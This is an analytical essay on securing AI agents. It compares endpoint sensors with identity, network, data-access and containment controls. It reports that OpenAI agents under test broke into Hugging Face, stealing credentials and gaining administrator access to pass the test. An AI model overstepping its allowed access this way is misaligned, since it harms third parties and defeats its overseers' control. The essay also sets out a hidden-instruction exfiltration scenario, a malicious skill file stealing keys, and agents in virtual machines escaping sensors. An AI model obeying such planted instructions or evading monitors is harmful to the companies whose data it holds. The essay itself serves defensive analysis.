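Staged releases delay some customers' protection against a new malicious package. If CrowdStrike identified the poisoned charting package three hours after its release and took six more hours to send the warning to every customer, some laptops could still install it in the ninth hour. CrowdStrike didn't say in its announcement whether it sends package warnings in stages. Sending warnings faster would protect more people, but would leave less time to notice a mistake in a warning.

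## Is agent risk an endpoint problem?

The case for controlling agents on the computer where they run combines three claims: the computer gives the best view of what an agent does, it is the best place to stop a harmful action, and control there is enough. A company could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that the computer gives the best view but still doing most of its blocking at the database.

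### CrowdStrike's argument and how it changed

CrowdStrike accepts that an agent may reason elsewhere, such as on a model provider's servers, but argues that it must act through the operating system, which opens its files, starts its programs and makes its connections. The operating system removes the files when an agent deletes a folder, whatever model, tool or command the agent uses, so a sensor there can record the deletion without a hook from the agent's maker.

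The alternatives to endpoint security all have gaps. Reviewing an agent's settings shows what could go wrong, and a policy can make it less likely, but CrowdStrike argues that only a control that works while the agent is running can stop harm already under way. An identity system may record only that a valid user logged in. A gateway receives the conversation but no record of what a script does afterwards. The case for endpoint security is strongest for actions that begin and end on one machine, such as deleting a folder.

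In a press release on 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike called the endpoint "the only enforcement point" with a complete view of execution and said that agents reason and plan there. Its blog post the same day made the weaker claim that the endpoint is "a critical control point". The blog post is more accurate for most coding assistants, because their models run on remote servers.

By 3 November, Sentonas was saying that stopping an agent took controls on the agent, the network and the endpoint together. That contradicts the claim that endpoint control is enough, but is consistent with the claim that the endpoint gives the best view. CrowdStrike still runs all three kinds of control from one sensor, and it has promised to add identity controls that will determine what an agent can access.

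The slogans overstate the change. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) called the endpoint the "epicenter" of AI security, but in the same press release it said that agents also work in online services and the cloud, and announced separate products for both.

NAND Research considers the endpoint a sound place to observe a running agent, but says Guardian's wider success depends partly on how it performs in independent tests against real attacks. The firm also reports CrowdStrike's figure of 99% detection in under 100 milliseconds, but that figure is for attacks in prompts, which a gateway can inspect too.

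### One hidden instruction and four agents

Suppose a company asks four agents to summarise the week's support tickets, and one ticket contains a hidden instruction to copy the customer list and send it to an outside address. The first agent is a coding assistant on a laptop, and the second runs in a virtual machine on that laptop. The third runs in a cloud container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The fourth runs inside Agentforce, Salesforce's service for building and running agents on its own platform.

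If a customer list is a file on the laptop, the endpoint sensor is best placed to monitor its use, because it can record which program opened the file and which address that program then contacted. If the list is in a cloud database, the sensor records the command or connection sent to the database, but only the database can record which customers' details it returned. Shteinberg points out that a local agent can use its identity to reach cloud infrastructure, stored documents and email, so it can do much of its damage on other computers.

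Critics disagree about how much ordinary EDR records even on the laptop. SentinelOne's Chris Corde told Alspach that traditional EDR can't see agents because they sit inside agent platforms. At the RSA Conference, Oded Vanunu of Check Point, which sells both network and endpoint security, argued that coding assistants' broad access makes them invisible to EDR, according to daily.dev's summary, *How AI Coding Tools Crushed the Endpoint Security Fortress*. Vanunu's team also reported six vulnerabilities in these tools, including one that let attackers replace a command a Cursor user had approved with a malicious one.

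Corde's "invisible" is too strong. In Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, records from the company's own endpoint product show coding agents setting off rules written to catch human attackers, so the product must record at least some of what agents do. Kevin Skapinetz, an investor, describes the gap better in TechOperators' *The Endpoint Wars Just Restarted (Rise of the AI Agents)*, writing that EDR records the mechanics of an agent's theft in full but has no field for who wrote the instruction. Corde is right if he means that conventional EDR lacks the prompt, or can't tell apart several agents inside one program.

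According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork handles the conversation, web requests, and file reads and writes in connected folders directly on the device, but runs shell commands and code that Claude writes in a separate Linux virtual machine. A sensor on the laptop could therefore record Claude opening the customer list, but not a script inside the virtual machine that searched it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said this isolation from security tools was deliberate. CrowdStrike has since arranged to run its sensor inside the virtual machine.

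Anthropic's own audit logs didn't fill the gap because they left out Cowork activity. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* says companies could export events to a SIEM, but the export left out prompts and tool names by default.

An employee can create the same blind spot with Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, an ordinary Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Canale and Soulis report that Agent Detector misses agents inside that virtual machine.

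Corde also told Alspach that Claude on a user's device is a virtual machine with the language model embedded in it, which would leave a network gateway with no conversation to inspect. But Claude's models run on Anthropic's servers, so the conversation does cross the network. Corde's other objection is better founded, since a gateway has no direct record of what an agent's commands do to local files.

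A sensor on a developer's laptop records almost nothing about an agent running in a cloud container, except perhaps the developer starting the job. If the developer's company controls the cloud machine, it can put a sensor there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) includes such a sensor as one of seven layers of protection for agents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers. If an outside provider controls the machine, as with GitHub's cloud coding agent, the customer can install only what the provider allows.

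Agentforce runs on Salesforce's servers, where customers can't install a sensor. They depend on the records and controls that Salesforce offers, either directly or through another vendor's product. In a March press release, CrowdStrike offered a way to see Agentforce agents' activity, permissions and access to data. It also promised runtime controls for agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio but listed none for Agentforce. In November, CrowdStrike said it was extending Guardian to online services but didn't name Agentforce.

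The table assumes that the company has set up each control properly.

| Agent | Endpoint sensor | Identity controls | Network controls | Platform and database controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant on a laptop | Records and can stop processes, file access and connections | Record logins and can refuse access to company systems, but not to local files | Record destinations, and prompts sent through a gateway; can block both | Record and can refuse queries and changes to company data |
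| Agent in a virtual machine on the laptop | On the host, records work outside the virtual machine and can stop the whole machine; needs to be inside for the rest | As on the laptop | Record and can block traffic that leaves the virtual machine | The agent's maker decides what its logs and limits cover; the database can still refuse a query |
| Agent in a cloud container | On the laptop, almost nothing; on the cloud machine, can record and stop processes | Can give the agent its own account, limit it and cancel it | Can allow only listed destinations | Kubernetes and the database can record and refuse requests |
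| Agent in Agentforce | Nothing the agent does on Salesforce's servers; perhaps a prompt typed on the laptop | Can limit who uses the agent and what its account reaches | Usually only traffic between the company and Salesforce | Salesforce can record and stop the agent's work; the customer gets the controls Salesforce offers |

The endpoint gives the best view of what a laptop assistant does locally. It gives the best view of the agent in the virtual machine only if the sensor is inside that machine, and of the agent in the container only if the sensor is on the cloud machine. It does not give the customer the best view of the agent in Agentforce.

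### Where to stop the theft

To steal the customer list, the agent has to read it and then send it out. If the list is in a database, the database can reject the query whether it comes from a laptop, a container or Agentforce. This works even if the agent switches commands or the laptop has no sensor.

But the database's permissions allow the query if the agent is using the account of someone who may read the list. To judge that query, a product needs the user's request, which was only for a ticket summary. On a laptop, the sensor or a hook can collect that request. So the laptop may provide better information for judging whether an action is wrong, while the database can block it more reliably.

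Podala Narasimha gives the example of a Kubernetes rule that forbids agents to delete running applications or shut them down by reducing the number of copies to zero. The rule is enforced by the Kubernetes API server, which receives every request to change the system, so it holds even if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the company's gateway. A sensor on the agent's machine would have to recognise every command or script that could send such a request, whereas the server only has to check the request.

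If a coding assistant deletes the only copy of a developer's work from a laptop, the command never goes through a database or an identity system, so controls there can't stop it. A sandbox, hook or sensor on the laptop could prevent the deletion, as could a gateway that withholds the model's reply.

Skapinetz gives a good example in favor of endpoint controls, although he uses it to argue that operating-system sensors act too late. Researchers showed that a malicious skill file could steal SSH keys and cloud credentials while the assistant was still preparing the file, before the model had read any of it. A gateway that checks the model's replies can't help, because there is no reply yet. A sensor that sends events elsewhere for analysis before responding would probably be too late. But a sandbox on the computer that already forbids access to the keys would stop the theft.

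Endpoint control also requires the company to know about the computer. Wermuth notes that contractors' personal laptops and machines that teams set up themselves often have no sensor. Wermuth recommends deploying security policies through device-management software instead, as Safety's product does, and says this covers even machines the company has forgotten. That may be true of a forgotten laptop that someone once enrolled in the software, but it doesn't help with a contractor's laptop that nobody enrolled. The database can still reject queries from that laptop.

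### Limiting what an agent can reach

Other companies and researchers would rather limit an agent's access in advance than rely on spotting a harmful action in time. They disagree about which access matters most, and many of them sell the control they recommend.

**Identity and short-lived credentials.** In *AI Agent Threat Response*, McDaniel (2026) argues that what matters is how much an agent could reach before any alert fired. An agent with a valid key can look normal until it has used the key. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but he still considers runtime detection necessary, especially for spotting permitted steps that are dangerous in combination.

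Attackers took more than ten valid credentials from over 44% of the machines compromised in one wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, according to a chart caption in McDaniel's article. The article's text gives the figure more broadly, as a share of developer laptops. The figure shows how much an attacker can find on a developer's machine, but it isn't an estimate for all developers' laptops.

Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can do with a stolen key. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway exchanges the user's token for one with fewer permissions that names both the user and the agent. The server behind each tool then allows only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take. An attacker who stole a 15-minute token ten minutes after it was issued would have five minutes to use it, whereas a permanent key would work until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled the key.

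NHI Management Group, which specialises in the accounts that software uses, calls the scope of an agent's identity the "decisive control point". It argues that EDR can record a process but can't judge whether the agent should have reached a particular repository or API. An identity system can't fully judge that either, because it can check whether an account has permission to read a customer list, but not whether anyone wanted the agent to read it this time.

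In Help Net Security's *SentinelOne addresses identity risk across endpoints, browsers, and AI workflows*, SentinelOne similarly says that authorisation alone is not enough and that a product must keep checking behaviour and withdraw access when necessary. SentinelOne sells both identity and endpoint products, so this is also an argument for buying them together.

Coding assistants are especially hard to limit in this way because they inherit the developer's access and appear in logs as the developer, as Margin of Safety's *Developer Workflow Security* notes. A company can add permission checks to MCP tools, but many assistants can bypass them by running a command-line program directly. The essay, which also appears on the site of the investor Forgepoint Capital, predicts that independent companies will last longest in identity and containment, among other areas, which also matters to people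 choosing investments.

**Default-deny access to data.** In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, would restrict access at the point where the agent fetches data. They object to using a prompt to tell the agent to show people only what they may see, because someone can persuade the agent to ignore that instruction. They say the company's access system should apply the user's permissions to each query and filter the results before they reach the model.

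In the support-ticket example, an employee who can't open the full customer list in the ordinary application couldn't get it through the agent either. The hidden instruction could make the agent request the list, but the request would fail because the employee lacks permission. This permission check protects the data wherever the agent runs. It doesn't help if the employee is a sales manager who is allowed to export the whole list, or if there is already a copy on the laptop.

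AWS sells the cloud services and access controls that many companies would use to build data controls, but Rittenhouse and Johnson don't treat data controls as sufficient. They also advise companies to monitor their riskiest agents and collect at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. Pogorelec points out that those agents are running throughout that month.

**Network control.** Podala Narasimha's design blocks all outgoing connections from the agent except name lookups and connections to the company's gateway and a short list of outside addresses, typically just the model provider's. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually get no outside access. The hijacked agent could still read the customer list but couldn't send it directly to the attacker's address.

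CrowdStrike's objection about local models is a good reason not to rely on the network to read prompts. It is a much weaker objection to a network rule that limits where data can be sent, because the customer list has to cross the network even if the conversation with the model doesn't.

Dereus Caldwell of Trend Micro, another endpoint security vendor, objects that a proxy shows which address an agent contacted but not what the agent did. That matters because an agent can delete files or change company records without contacting a suspicious address. Caldwell doesn't think endpoint security is enough by itself either, and wants it to be part of a larger system that detects when an attacker disables the sensor.

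A short list of allowed destinations suits an agent that summarises tickets, but a coding assistant may need package registries, documentation sites and code repositories, some of which accept uploads.

**Containment.** Margin of Safety describes separating an agent from the developer's files, SSH keys and browser logins by running it in a sandbox on the laptop or in a remote container. The essay says remote containers are more secure but make the tools more complex and may slow them down.

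Podala Narasimha, SANS and AWS also share a rule for deciding which access to remove. An agent is most dangerous when it reads untrusted content, has sensitive access and can communicate externally. If any one of these is missing, a hidden instruction can do much less. The ticket agent doesn't need to contact unfamiliar addresses, so its owner can remove that ability without losing much. A coding assistant often needs all three for a single task, because it reads outside documentation, edits private code and downloads packages.

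Containment can also make monitoring harder. A sensor on the laptop can't record commands run inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, but the virtual machine keeps those commands away from most of the laptop. A security team that judges the virtual machine only by visibility would call it a blind spot, even if it prevented a theft.

### The endpoint as one of five planes

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) combines these controls, of which the endpoint is only one. In its design, a "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may act, and network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry out the decision. Tallam works at Kamiwaza, which sells software for running AI inside companies.

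For each proposed action *a*, the reasoning plane considers ⟨p, π, s, h⟩. Here *p* is the chain of people and agents behind the request, π is the agent's plan, *s* is the state of the session, and *h* is the history of earlier decisions. It then returns:

D(a) = ⟨o, P_net, P_id, P_ep, P_data, e⟩

The term *o* is the outcome, which can be more than yes or no. For example, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, change its request or ask a person. The four *P* terms are instructions for the network, identity, endpoint and data controls, and *e* is a record of the decision.

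This design is meant to catch harm that results from a combination of permitted steps. The ticket agent may have permission to read the customer list and to send outside messages, so separate controls could allow both. The reasoning plane records that the agent has read confidential data and can then block outside messages for the rest of the session.

Tallam also limits an agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain has in common:

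C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose an employee can read tickets, read the customer list and send email, but their agent is only allowed to read tickets and send email. The agent can't open the customer list, even though the employee can. If it passes the job to another agent, that agent can't gain the permission either.

Tallam gives the endpoint a much smaller job than CrowdStrike does. The endpoint control checks that the machine is in an acceptable state before an action runs there, for example that nobody has changed its security settings. Tallam argues that no other plane can deal with compromised machines or missing checks of this kind. But this job does not include following a script's actions after it starts, which is one of CrowdStrike's main reasons for having a sensor. A company would still want some way to follow those actions.

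Nobody has tested the full design with working agents. Tallam built and measured the core of the decision engine, which takes less than ten microseconds per decision. Enforcing a decision would take longer. Tallam estimates less than a millisecond for network rules, tens of milliseconds for identity checks, and sometimes seconds for a detailed check of data. If a control that must approve an action fails, the design blocks the action. This is safer than letting the action through unchecked, but an outage in one control could stop many agents at once.

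Getting the agent's plan may be harder. Tallam concedes that in most current agents, the hook is least explicit at the point where the agent forms a plan. In an assistant that works one step at a time, the plan may be just the text the model is about to generate. An employee's home-made script wouldn't send its plan to the reasoning plane, so the other controls would have to block any request the reasoning plane hadn't approved.

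Such restrictions can also make an agent less useful. Tallam cites CaMeL, a research system that prevents untrusted data from changing what an agent does next. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without that protection. A security team might accept the loss for an agent with access to customer records, but developers might object to it in an assistant they use all day.

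### An agent that broke into another company

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, says the agents stole credentials and obtained administrator access to several internal groups of servers. He says they were trying to pass the test, not to cause damage.

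The agents presumably ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, and they did their damage on Hugging Face's servers. A sensor in OpenAI's test environment could have recorded the agents' commands as they started, and OpenAI could have compared them with the agents' instructions. A sensor at Hugging Face could have recorded only what happened on Hugging Face's servers. Neither company would have learned much from a sensor on an employee's laptop.

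Kurtz says Hugging Face's security tools recorded the activity but didn't raise enough alarms for anyone to page the administrators. If so, recording the activity wasn't enough. Kurtz concludes that defenders need AI models as capable as the attackers'. CrowdStrike launched such a product on the day of his speech, so his conclusion was also a sales argument.

Other controls might have helped. OpenAI could have restricted outgoing connections from the test, and Hugging Face could have used shorter-lived credentials, which might have limited what the agents could do with the stolen ones. Kurtz's account is too brief to show whether either company already had such controls or whether they would have worked. He thinks the agents' limited goal, rather than any defence, prevented worse damage.

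### Disagreements about the word "endpoint"

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an endpoint. Kurtz told SiliconANGLE that AI models run on endpoints and in cloud containers, and that CrowdStrike already covers both. TechnologyMatch, a site that introduces buyers to security vendors, says EDR cannot monitor agents that companies host in the cloud, and assigns those agents to a separate category of cloud security software. The two claims are compatible if Kurtz means the whole Falcon platform and TechnologyMatch means only the product installed on laptops.

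Tallam uses the word even more broadly, counting a container, an agent's runtime or a serverless function as a possible endpoint. (A serverless function is code that a cloud provider runs on request, on machines the customer doesn't manage.) Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* describes the modern endpoint as a stack of agent software, AI models and skills, not just a Windows or Mac device. The company sells Koi to secure that kind of software, so the wider definition suits its product.

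It is more useful to ask who controls the computer an agent runs on than whether that computer is an endpoint. The company controls the laptop, the company or a cloud provider controls the container's machine, and Salesforce controls the servers behind Agentforce. If an endpoint is any computer on which an agent runs, all four agents run on endpoints, but a Salesforce customer still can't install a sensor on those servers.

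Green Abstracts' *Agent Endpoint Security and the Locality dichotomy*, a practitioner's critique of new startups in this market, argues that a product isn't really lightweight if the model judging an agent's intent runs on the laptop, and isn't really endpoint security if the model runs in the cloud. The second objection is mostly about the name, since EDR products have long sent records to a central server while a local sensor blocks threats. But the model's location does affect how well the product works, because a cloud model may respond too late to stop a theft that takes seconds, while a small local model may make more mistakes.

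Other critics think "agentic endpoint security" is too narrow a name. Wermuth points out that a developer can install a malicious editor extension with no agent involved. Margin of Safety prefers "developer workflow security" because the same risks continue in the automated systems that build and test code. The Shai-Hulud worm spread partly through GitHub Actions, one such system, which often runs on GitHub's machines. A broader name might remind buyers to ask about those machines.

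The most important factual disagreement is about where agents do their work. Corde says most of the behaviour SentinelOne observes isn't in the traffic that network appliances inspect, because people run agents on their own devices. Darley, who also has a product to sell, writes in *Rethinking Security* that agents "rarely live on the endpoint alone" and act through online services and APIs. Both may be right, since an agent can run on a laptop and still do most of its work through other systems.

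Skapinetz thinks that agents are most concentrated on developers' machines today but that this could change. He expects the market for AI endpoint security to be smaller than investors have assumed if companies move agent work to managed cloud platforms with good enough controls of their own. He says nobody building or funding these products talks about that possibility.

None of the three gives a count of agents by location. A company choosing between these products would do better to count its own agents on laptops, in its cloud accounts and in services such as Salesforce, and check which can reach its most important data.
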